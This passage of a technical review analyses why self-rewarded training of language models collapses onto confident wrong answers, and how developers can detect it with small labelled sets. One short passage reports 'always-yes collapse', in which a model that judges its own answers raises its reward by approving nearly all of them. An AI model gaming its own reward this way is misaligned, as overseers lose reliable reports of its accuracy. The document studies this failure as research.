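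Training on a small set of test questions can also be unsafe, although He and colleagues recommend it as a safe use. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost all of the model's majority votes were wrong. The share of sampled answers that matched the most common answer to each question approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

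The evidence on larger models is mixed. In experiments by He and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters became unstable sooner than one with 1.7 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that larger models react more strongly to errors in the reward, but two comparisons can't establish a trend. Intuitor improved models of up to 14 billion parameters. Zuo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model also improved, but on test sets of at most 500 questions, so its gains don't show how a model of that size would respond to a long run on thousands of problems.

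## Why do mistakes spread when many questions are trained together?

The number of questions in the training set affects whether a model collapses, even when the number of updates stays the same. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO, the large set of mathematics problems on which their longer runs collapsed. The subsets ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems, and every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they ran the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of those with 512 did.

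Too much repetition can't be the cause, because the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest run and only about once in the largest. The single-question calculations don't explain the result either, because they don't account for how many other questions are in the set.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems by learning isolated facts, while many problems force it to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model on the training problems. After 600 updates it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These are presumably averages per token, because a model that goes from giving an answer half the time to always giving it has a KL divergence of at least 0.69 over whole responses. The difference fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since any model that collapses must move away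 from its starting point. It also doesn't explain why a larger set would move the model towards one common answer.

### Training on wrong majorities

Training on small sets stayed stable even when almost all the self-assigned labels were wrong. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer won the vote with more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model on these problems, using votes among eight responses as labels. In a few early updates one or two of the votes were right, and after 100 updates none were. The model's responses increasingly agreed on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

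In a smaller experiment, they trained the model separately on each of six MATH500 problems, using each response's average log-probability as its reward. The response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

Those two problems were a favourable choice. Both had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly in the earlier 25-problem experiment, and its most confident response to them was usually correct. So sharpening on one question can sharpen the answers to others, which helps if the model already favours the right answers to those questions. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

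### A parameter for each question and one for all

In Ding's theory, the size of the training set matters because questions share parameters. Suppose there are N yes-or-no questions, and zᵢ is the model's log-odds of answering "yes" to question i:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number or a habit of giving short answers.

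Each update uses a small batch of questions. If the training set doubles in size, each question comes up half as often, so its own parameter learns half as fast. The shared parameter still learns from every question in every batch. Let F(z) be the average push that a majority-vote reward gives a single question, which for three samples is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), with p as the probability of "yes". The average change in zᵢ per update is then

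(η / N) × F(zᵢ) + η × λ² × (average of F over all N questions)

where η is the step size. The factor λ appears twice because it scales both the effect of each question on v and the effect of v on each question. The first term shrinks as the training set grows, but the second doesn't.

Suppose that half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", all equally strongly. Their pushes on v cancel, so v doesn't move on average. But because sampling is random, a few batches may shift every question slightly towards "yes". The next table shows how the pushes change if that shift adds 0.1 to every question's log-odds.

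| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Push from questions leaning "yes" | Push from questions leaning "no" | Net effect on v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62% | 0.067 towards "yes" | 0.047 towards "no" | the shift grows |
| 90% | 0.068 towards "yes" | 0.076 towards "no" | the shift shrinks |

At 62%, a question's push gets stronger as the model becomes more certain of its answer. The shift makes the model more certain on the "yes" questions and less certain on the "no" questions, so the "yes" questions push harder. At 90%, the push gets weaker as certainty rises, because there is little probability left to move. The "yes" questions then push less than the "no" questions, which cancels the shift.

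The two effects balance where F is largest. With three samples per question, that point is at log-odds of ln(2 + √3), about 1.32, or a probability of about 79%. Taking more samples per question lowers it, to log-odds of 0.89 with 16 samples.

### The critical number of questions

A shared shift has only limited time to grow, because each question is also becoming more certain of its own answer. Once the questions pass 79%, they start to resist the shift. Let a be the size of the log-odds at which they all start, and w the size of the shared shift. Per update,

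a grows by (η / N) × F(a)

w grows by η × λ² × F′(a) × w

where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation, and adding up the growth from the starting confidence to the 79% point gives

total growth factor of w = exp(λ² × N × G), with G = ln(F_max / F(a))

F_max is the largest value of F, about 0.096. If chance first produces a shift of size δ, it becomes large enough to change answers when δ × exp(λ²NG) is about 1. The critical number of questions is therefore

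N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

For λ = 0.1 and questions that start at log-odds of 0.5 (the 62% case), F(a) is 0.058 and G is 0.514. The shift needed to flip a question is only roughly a, so the formula leaves out a constant. Ding therefore fits the whole numerator to simulations and gets 2.64. The critical number of questions is then 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 514. Before the questions settle, a chance shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 questions and 171 with 1,000.

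Above the critical number, questions that leaned towards "no" switch to "yes", including those on which "no" was right. "Yes" becomes the answer to every question, even though it is wrong for some, and the majority-vote reward approaches its maximum. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues similarly gave the same final answer to almost every problem.

The theory also fits the runs of 600 updates. With 32 questions, each one settles early and the shared shift stops growing, but with thousands, they barely settle and the shift can keep growing throughout the run. Nobody has measured λ for that model, though, so we don't yet know whether the theory predicts a threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

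### Models that start out unsure

The shared shift has more time to grow when the model starts out less certain. In Ding's simulations with λ at 0.1, the critical number was 189 when every question started at 54% and 8,740 when they started at 75%. When they all started above 79%, no answer changed in any run, even with as many as 16,384 questions and, for most sizes, ten times as much training.

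Average confidence can be misleading. When 30% of the questions started at 57% confidence and the rest at 88%, the simulations still collapsed at about 14,700 questions, because the unsure minority was enough to amplify the shift early on.

Language models show a similar pattern. He and colleagues compared two base models with versions also trained on example answers. The base models had higher entropy at the start and collapsed sooner. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while its tuned version improved before collapsing later. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while its tuned version's stayed above 80%. But the tuned models had also learned more about solving problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

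Ding suggests training first on questions the model is already confident about, or training on small groups of questions, to stay below the critical number. Ding hasn't tested either idea. At best, they would stop one answer from spreading across questions. The model would still settle on its wrong answer to any question where it is confidently wrong.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

The theory's averages mostly held in the simulations, even though these used random sampling, real votes and small batches. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, slightly more than the theory's inverse-square rule predicts. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled the critical number.

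Larger votes raised the critical number, from about 550 with three samples to about 1,560 with 16. He and colleagues found that larger votes caused earlier collapse, which seems to conflict with this result, but they trained on about 17,000 problems, which may have been well above the critical number in every case. Larger votes also make F steeper near 50%, so a shared shift should grow faster once it can grow.

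Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, it was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. Ding continued the training with only a majority-vote reward.

Ding built one version with no shared direction by running the network on the six digits, running it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second output from the first. Any change that adds the same amount to every output cancels in the subtraction. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding the same trainable number to every output. When that number had at least as strong an effect as a question's own parameters, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

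The subtraction also builds in the rule that swapping the halves reverses the correct answer, which is always true in this task. This rule alone is unlikely to be what protected the network, because the network kept the rule in the runs with the added number and still collapsed.

The ordinary version collapsed more often with larger training sets. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more. Making the network less certain at the start also led to more collapses.

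The theory was much worse at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the network's shared and separate effects before training and put them into the simulation. The results ranked the runs well by risk, but they predicted the more common outcome in only 71% of cases, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. In one condition, G was zero to three decimal places, so almost no runs should have collapsed, but 17 of 42 did.

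Part of the error arises because the shared effects change as the network learns, so a measurement before training can't guarantee that a run is safe. The experiments are good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but Ding tested no pretrained language models.

### A bonus that keeps answers balanced

If the danger is that every answer becomes "yes", one remedy is to reward a balanced mixture. Ding adds this bonus to the objective for each batch:

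β × H(p̄), with H(p̄) = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the average probability of "yes" over the batch. This marginal entropy is highest when p̄ is one half. The model can still be certain about each question, as long as its answers balance across questions. Arazo and colleagues trained their image classifier with a similar penalty.

The theory predicts that a β above one half always stops the drift towards one answer. In the simulations, a bonus this large prevented collapse at every size tested, and accuracy stayed at the level ordinary sharpening would have produced.

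In the Transformer, the bonus prevented the drift towards one answer. Nearly all answers ended up the same in seven of eight runs without it, but in none of the 24 runs with β at 0.5 or more. Accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had learned to confidently answer "yes" to about half the questions and "no" to the rest, regardless of which answers were right.

Ding attributes this to the network's many shared directions. One direction might push half the questions towards "yes" and the other half towards "no", according to some irrelevant feature of the digits. This leaves p̄ at one half, so the bonus has no effect on that drift. Once the bonus blocks the strongest drift, the next strongest can take over. The bonus is also unsuitable when the right answers are not evenly split between "yes" and "no".

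### Sharing can help as well

Some shared parameters strengthen the model's existing preference on each question instead of pushing all questions towards the same answer. Ding includes this effect in an extended version of the theory. Training on one question then makes the model more certain about others, so its answers settle faster and a common shift has less time to grow. If the effect is strong enough, the model doesn't collapse however many questions are trained together. In simulations with λ at 0.1, the effect prevented collapse when it was about half as strong as λ.

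This could also explain why training on wrong majorities improved other tests. Sharpening on 32 wrongly answered problems may have made the model more certain on those tests, where its preferred answers were more often right. Ding doesn't test this, and the gains may have come partly from learning to give usable answers.

Larger models can also improve mostly through changes that affect many tasks at once. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software tasks, with a reward based on running tests. Its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The unseen tasks would have gained much less if training had mostly affected tasks one at a time. The rewards in that experiment were reliable, but with self-assigned rewards, the same shared changes could presumably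 spread errors just as widely.

### Evidence from language models

Other experiments have found common directions like Ding's v in language models. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to choose between two verdicts, such as whether a program is correct or has a bug. On a logic task, they measured how strongly an update on one item affects the verdicts on others. The effect on items with the opposite right answer was 1.03 times the effect on items with the same right answer, so the update moved almost every verdict in the same direction by a similar amount.

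They also trained a model only on programs with bugs. Before training, it called 80% of correct programs correct, but by step 30 it called none of them correct. This shows how quickly a verdict can spread to questions on which it is wrong. The experiment doesn't test Ding's threshold, because the rewards came from a fixed scheme and a program that checked the model's evidence.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a similar failure called "always-yes collapse", in which a model that checks its own answers approves almost all of them. The same network is trained both to answer and to judge, so it can increase its reward by judging more leniently.

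These effects may arise partly because a model represents different texts similarly. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the internal vectors from which two models of about 3 billion parameters compute their next token. The average cosine similarity between unrelated examples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When these vectors point in similar directions, part of every update raises the rewarded token's score in all contexts, though another part depends on the context and can counteract this. Updates from different prompts can also conflict, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a single shared parameter is a considerable simplification.

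### What might be shared among preference pairs

In preference tuning, the two answers in a pair have no fixed labels such as "yes" and "no". But a model could still learn a general preference that applies to every pair, such as for longer answers, a warmer tone or agreement with the user. Ding's theory doesn't cover preference pairs, so applying it to them is an inference.

Some evidence suggests that preference data contain a common direction. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) took 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback and averaged the difference between a model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers. Adding this average to the model's activations lowered its preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39. But a single vector can't represent preferences that depend on the prompt, and we can't tell from the average alone whether it reflects length, tone or real quality. *MetaSteer* (2026)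 treats DPO as roughly adding one fixed direction, but warns that the mathematics for one pair doesn't imply that all pairs share a direction.

Length is a plausible candidate because, in the DICE experiment without a length penalty, the self-labelled winners were much longer on average than the losers. Labels that lopsided would make a shared preference for length grow from the first update, without a chance shift to start it. Ding's threshold, which assumes a balanced start, would then be too optimistic.

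DPO may also behave differently from a live majority vote, because its labels stay fixed within a round. Suppose the longer answer is self-labelled as better in half the pairs, the shorter answer in the other half, and every margin is 1. A shared change raises the preference for the longer answer by 0.1 on every pair. Pairs labelled "longer" now have a margin of 1.1 and a DPO weight of 0.25, while pairs labelled "shorter" have a margin of 0.9 and a weight of 0.29. On balance, training then pushes the model back towards shorter answers. Since DPO's weight always falls as the margin grows, this holds at every level of confidence, unlike in Ding's model.

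A shared drift could still grow between rounds. When the model labels the pairs again, a slightly stronger preference for length could change the winner in near ties. The new labels would then favour longer answers overall, and the next round would train the model on that imbalance.

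## How can one tell that confidence has stopped tracking correctness?

A drift like this can make a model more certain of its answers while more of them are wrong. A developer who knows the correct answers to some questions can check for this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. A developer without known answers could ask the model to check its own work, but this may be unreliable because preference tuning can change how well a model recognises its own errors, even when every training label is correct.

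### Fewer errors flagged after DPO

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school math problems with known answers. They trained one version to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts ("PASS" or "FAIL") on proposed answers. Each version then solved test problems and checked its own answers. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and sample sizes.

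| Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| Trained on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| Trained on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

There were so few errors that the drop for the version trained on solutions could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 42 percentage points.

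The two versions also seem to have changed in different ways. Training on verdicts mostly made the model more cautious about answering "FAIL". It missed more errors, but 19 of its 28 flags were right, compared with 40 of 79 before training. Training on solutions also made the model miss more errors, but its flags were no more reliable, with only 21 of 52 right. It could have missed more partly because it now solved the problems on which it used to notice its mistakes. But it made only 12 fewer errors. Even if it had previously flagged all 12, it should still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47 (60%), rather than 21.

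### Calibration can improve while error detection gets worse

Calibration error measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average. To find mistakes, a developer also needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

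Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and averaged both measures over seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but their detailed results are more mixed. Calibration error fell with both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy. AUROC barely changed with GRPO. It fell on average with DPO, but nearly all of that drop came from grade-school mathematics, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks, it rose clearly on two, fell on two and hardly changed on two.

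Calibration error isn't enough to tell whether confidence tracks correctness. On the mathematics task, it fell from 0.069 to 0.047 even though the model had become much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 94% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has a calibration error of only 0.06, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

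Confidence can also bunch at the extremes. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up information whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After training by imitation, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

### Confident hallucinations

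A model's most harmful errors are those it makes with near certainty, because no confidence threshold will catch them. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted these errors on 22,267 factual questions for five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after their developers' post-training. It classed an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

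| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

The tuned models also gave many more confident right answers, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the raw counts.

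Some of the increase in confident errors comes from the prompt. The original models saw two example questions with answers, while the tuned models saw a chat-style request. In a separate comparison by Huang and colleagues, a tuned Llama-3-8B made 637 confident errors with the chat format and 108 with a plain question, against 18 for the original model. Switching to the plain question removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and most of it for Llama-3-8B, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights. The counts differ between their comparisons (the tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another). With plain questions, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals.

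To see which stage of training was responsible, they followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after imitation training, to 621 after DPO and to 852 after reinforcement learning with checked answers. So reliable rewards didn't prevent overconfidence on other questions. The rise after imitation training seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that imitation improved calibration. But Xie's team trained on the tasks they tested, and included examples in which the model judged its own answers.

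Asking the model again does little to reveal these errors. Huang and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong confident answers from each of two tuned models and drew ten new samples per question. Agreement among the samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. This is expected, since a model will usually repeat an answer it gives with near certainty. Output entropy did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but would still miss many mistakes.

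### Margins without a limit

Huang and colleagues blame part of the problem on DPO's loss. The gradient for each pair is scaled by σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by separating the two answers further. They argue that if the pair concerns a fact the reference model doesn't know, the model becomes nearly certain of an answer without learning anything about the subject.

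The last step of this argument doesn't follow, because the margin compares two answers and doesn't measure how probable either one is. Suppose both start at 1%, and the rejected one falls to one in 100 million. With β at 0.1, the margin is now about 1.4, but the chosen answer can still be at 1%. The squeezing effect tends to move the probability taken from rejected answers to whichever answers the model already rates most probable. That could produce confident errors, but they needn't be the chosen answers. The margin's growth also slows sharply as it widens, and at a margin of 5 the push to widen it further is under 1% of its maximum.

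Their remedy puts a ceiling M on the margin:

loss = −log σ(min(m, M)), with M = 3.8 × e^(−H / log V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, and V is the vocabulary size. Once the margin reaches the ceiling M, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects the model. M is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of the first token and 1.4 when it considers every token equally likely. A question on which the reference model is confidently wrong therefore gets the highest ceiling.

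Varying the ceiling with entropy may not matter much. In a test on 2,000 questions, plain DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling left 142, and nine versions of the variable ceiling left 138 to 143.

They then ran DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs, which they call a stress test:

| Passes | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy | With ceiling: confident errors | With ceiling: accuracy |
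| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

One pass of DPO hardly changed the number of confident errors, which was 1,615 before training. The ceiling made a clear difference only after several passes, and it didn't keep confidence in line with accuracy. With the ceiling, calibration error rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for plain DPO.

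The ceiling would probably be even weaker over repeated rounds of self-labelling. It limits how far the model moves from the reference model, so if a developer replaces the reference model between rounds, the margin can grow again.

### Three measures of a self-assigned reward

A developer can test the reward that the model derives from its confidence, rather than the confidence itself. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures. For each sampled answer, let r be the reward used in training, r\* the reward from a correct answer key, and r_own the reward based only on the model's own samples.

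noise = average of |r − r\*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r_own|

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − p / (1 − p)

Under-reward is how far r falls below r\* on average, over-reward is how far r exceeds r\* on average, and p is the share of correct samples. Tan and colleagues interpret a negative skew as a tendency to over-reward.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Five samples give the wrong answer W, two give the right answer R, and one gives a different wrong answer. The frequency reward in the last column is the share of the eight samples that gave the same answer.

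| Answer | Samples | Answer key | Majority-vote reward | Frequency reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The majority-vote reward is wrong by 1 on seven of the eight samples, so its noise is 7/8, or 0.875. The noise of the frequency reward is

(5 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125) / 8 = 0.594

The frequency reward has about a third less noise than the majority vote, but it would reinforce W almost as much, because GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group cancels most of the difference. W's score is +0.76 with the frequency reward and +0.77 with the majority vote. R's score is −1.07 instead of −1.29, so training still pushes it down. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, the frequency reward raised average accuracy on six tests from 25.7% to 27.1%. The majority vote raised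 it to 33.0%, and an answer key raised it to 38.9%.

Coupling is the only one of the three measures that a developer can compute without an answer key. But it is always 1 for rewards that, like these two, come entirely from the model's own samples, so a developer can't use it to detect when confidence has stopped tracking correctness. Low coupling doesn't guarantee quality either. When the model judged its own answers, coupling was lower, but average accuracy fell to 13.4%.

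The skew formula is misleading in this example. Under-reward is 2/8 and over-reward is 5/8, so the skew is 0.40 − 0.33 = +0.07, which suggests slight under-rewarding, yet every positive reward went to a wrong answer. The formula compares the errors with those random flips would produce, and random flips would also over-reward more often than under-reward here because most of the samples are wrong. The formula is also undefined when the vote is right, because there are no errors and it divides zero by zero. Reporting under-reward and over-reward separately would be clearer.

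### Which kind of error does the most harm?

Tan and colleagues varied the three factors separately. They generated 375,000 arithmetic problems, so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. They started with correct rewards and corrupted them in three ways: flipping some at random, flipping more in one direction than the other, and tying the rewards to the model's current predictions.

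More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, over-rewarding wrong answers did more damage than under-rewarding right ones. Under-rewarding weakens the push towards the right answer, while over-rewarding adds a push towards a wrong one. Coupling amplified the majority answer, which improved results when that answer was right and strengthened the error when it was wrong.

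A follow-up experiment used an ordinary majority-vote reward and corrected some of its errors with the answer key during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

This comparison is less even than the controlled one, because the two kinds of error need not be equally common. The eight-sample example has five over-rewards and only two under-rewards. Correcting the over-rewards leaves every reward at zero, so GRPO skips the question. Correcting the under-rewards instead leaves W and R with the same reward, and training reinforces both. This suggests much of the benefit comes from not training on questions where the majority is wrong.

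### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues train a model with a majority-vote reward and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. They use this measurement to choose a base model. A model that takes longer to collapse presumably started with confidence that matched correctness well, so it should also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key.

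Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later generally improved more on AIME 2024 after a full run with correct rewards. The collapse step predicted this improvement at least as well as a common alternative, how much more often a model solves a problem in 256 attempts than in one.

Updating the models after every question made them collapse sooner, which saved time. Three of the seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and the other four at steps 112, 128, 172 and 195. The test may therefore be better at separating weak candidates from strong ones than at ranking models within each group.

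The seven short runs totaled 662 steps. He and colleagues estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for seven full runs, a 5.6-fold saving. That estimate assumes 32 problems per step, and their default of 64 would halve the saving.

They also state that the method needs no correct answers, but this is true only of the training. Reward accuracy is measured against an answer key, so without one nobody can tell when it falls below 1%. A partial key could be enough. If a developer checked one response to each of about 300 randomly chosen questions and found the reward wrong every time, this would be good evidence that reward accuracy was below 1%. The developer could reuse the same 300 answers at every step and for every model.

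Reward accuracy also crosses the threshold too late to give useful warning. It can fall below 1% only when the majority answer is wrong on almost every question and the model gives hardly any other wrong answers. By then, nearly every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Label accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority answer is right, is better to watch during training because zero rewards correctly given to wrong answers don't inflate it.

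### What 200 true labels can reveal

None of these studies tests how many true labels a developer needs to monitor training, but standard statistics gives a rough guide. Suppose a developer sets aside 200 questions with known answers and never trains on them. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy will usually be within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200)

of it, which is about 6 points when p is 70%. These are some results the developer might see, with 95% intervals:

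| Quantity | Result | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 140 of 200 right (70%) | 63% to 76% |
| Change since an earlier checkpoint | 14 newly wrong, 4 newly right (−5 points) | −9 to −1 points |
| Errors among answers with at least 95% confidence | 12 of 120 (10%) | 6% to 17% |
| Accuracy on one subject | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 8% to 42% |

The second row depends on using the same questions at both checkpoints, so that only the changed answers contribute to the uncertainty. With 200 new questions at each checkpoint, the margin of error would be about 9 points, and a 5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

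The third row is the most direct test of whether confidence still tracks correctness. Among 120 answers given with at least 95% confidence, at most about six should be wrong, and twelve errors would be a clear warning. A developer would notice a change as large as the one in Mistral-7B, where post-training raised confident errors from about 1 to about 12 per 200 questions, but would probably miss the effect of eight passes of DPO, which raised them from about 15 to about 22 per 200.

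Calibration error is a poor choice for such a small set. With 200 answers split into ten bins of 20, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 70% would have a measured error of about 0.08. Comparing average confidence with accuracy over the whole set is more reliable, though overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

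The main weakness of a random sample is that it can miss problems in small subjects. If a subject makes up 1% of all questions, a random set of 200 will contain about two of them, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. A developer who suspects a problem in one subject therefore has to deliberately collect labels for it. Labeling extra answers that the model is very sure of also helps, because training reinforces confident errors most. Even if 200 confident answers contain no errors, the true error rate for such answers could be as high as 1.5%.

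Repeated use weakens the test. If a developer picks the best of 30 checkpoints by their scores on these 200 questions, the winning score is partly luck, and the developer needs a second set of questions to measure the model's real accuracy. Preference pairs are also harder to test with because their labels are judgements, which can be wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that ranked every pair correctly would score only 90%.

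### Signs that need no labels

Some symptoms of collapse show up in the model's outputs, but most of them have harmless explanations too:

| Sign | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The majority-vote reward approaches 1 | The model has settled on its answers to a small set of questions |
| Token entropy falls quickly | The model is learning, since entropy also falls with correct rewards |
| Answers become much shorter | The model has stopped rambling |
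| Text becomes repetitive | Few, if it continues |
| Unrelated questions get the same final answer | Few, unless only a handful of answers are possible |

The majority-vote reward is especially easy to misread, because it also reached 1 when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems and saw no collapse. Entropy is only slightly more informative. It fell faster when the reward came from the majority vote than when it came from an answer key, but a developer without a key can't make that comparison.

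Agreement among samples is also an unreliable sign of correctness. In the arithmetic experiments, Tan and colleagues drew 16 answers to each test problem. After training with a majority vote, 57.4% of single answers were right, and 60.2% of problems had at least one right answer among the 16. After training with an answer key, the figures were 93.2% and 95.5%. In both cases, the 16 answers to a problem were usually all right or all wrong, so high agreement would not have shown which model had learned arithmetic.

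Repetition and identical answers to unrelated questions are more specific signs, and a program can check for both at every step. But they detect only collapse that affects the model's general behaviour. None of these signs will appear if a model is confidently wrong about one subject but still gives fluent answers of normal length that differ from question to question.

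## Which safeguards bring in information the model does not already have?

When a model is confidently wrong and its own outputs don't reveal the mistake, correcting it requires information from elsewhere. We can test whether a safeguard supplies any by asking whether its rewards would change if a fact were different but the model stayed the same. For example, if someone's birthday were in May instead of March, a person who looked up the date would give different rewards, but a vote among the model's answers or a check for agreement with an earlier version of the model would give the same ones.

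Some questions contain all the information needed to answer them. To factor a number, for example, a model only has to do the calculation. A model can learn by checking its own answers to such questions, provided that checking is easier than solving.

### A small annotator trained on human labels

One source of outside information is a modest number of human labels, which a small model can extend to more data. For the weak annotator in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić take a model with 125 or 500 million parameters, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score s, and train it on 30% of the human preference labels. A stronger model, with up to 14 billion parameters, then trains on the annotator's labels for the other 70% of the pairs, with the weight

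w = 2 × (σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) − 0.5)

If the annotator gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of being better, the pair has a weight of 0.2. At 95%, the weight is 0.9. The earlier rule that let a model overrule its labels used the same formula, but with the margin of the model being trained instead of a frozen annotator's scores.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of its starting model. Averaged over two model families, three datasets and three loss functions, the rate was 69.1% with weighted annotator labels and 65.8% with human labels on the same pairs. The paper reports this 3.3-point difference as a relative improvement of "5%". In a second comparison, over eight sizes of strong model, the difference was 4.8 points. When GPT-4 was the judge in the first comparison, the difference was 4.2 points.

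These gains are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and the human-label result for what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter setup is 71.1% in one table and 61.8% in another. The starting models also differ, because each was first trained to imitate the chosen answers, which came from people in one case and from the annotator in the other. The two methods may therefore have had different baselines.

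The annotator agreed with the human labels on only 65% of pairs. When the small models trained with ordinary DPO compared answers by likelihood instead, they agreed on 54%, barely better than guessing. So a small model's raw confidence is almost useless here, and most of the information about preferences comes from the human labels. Increasing the annotator's size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters raised agreement only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

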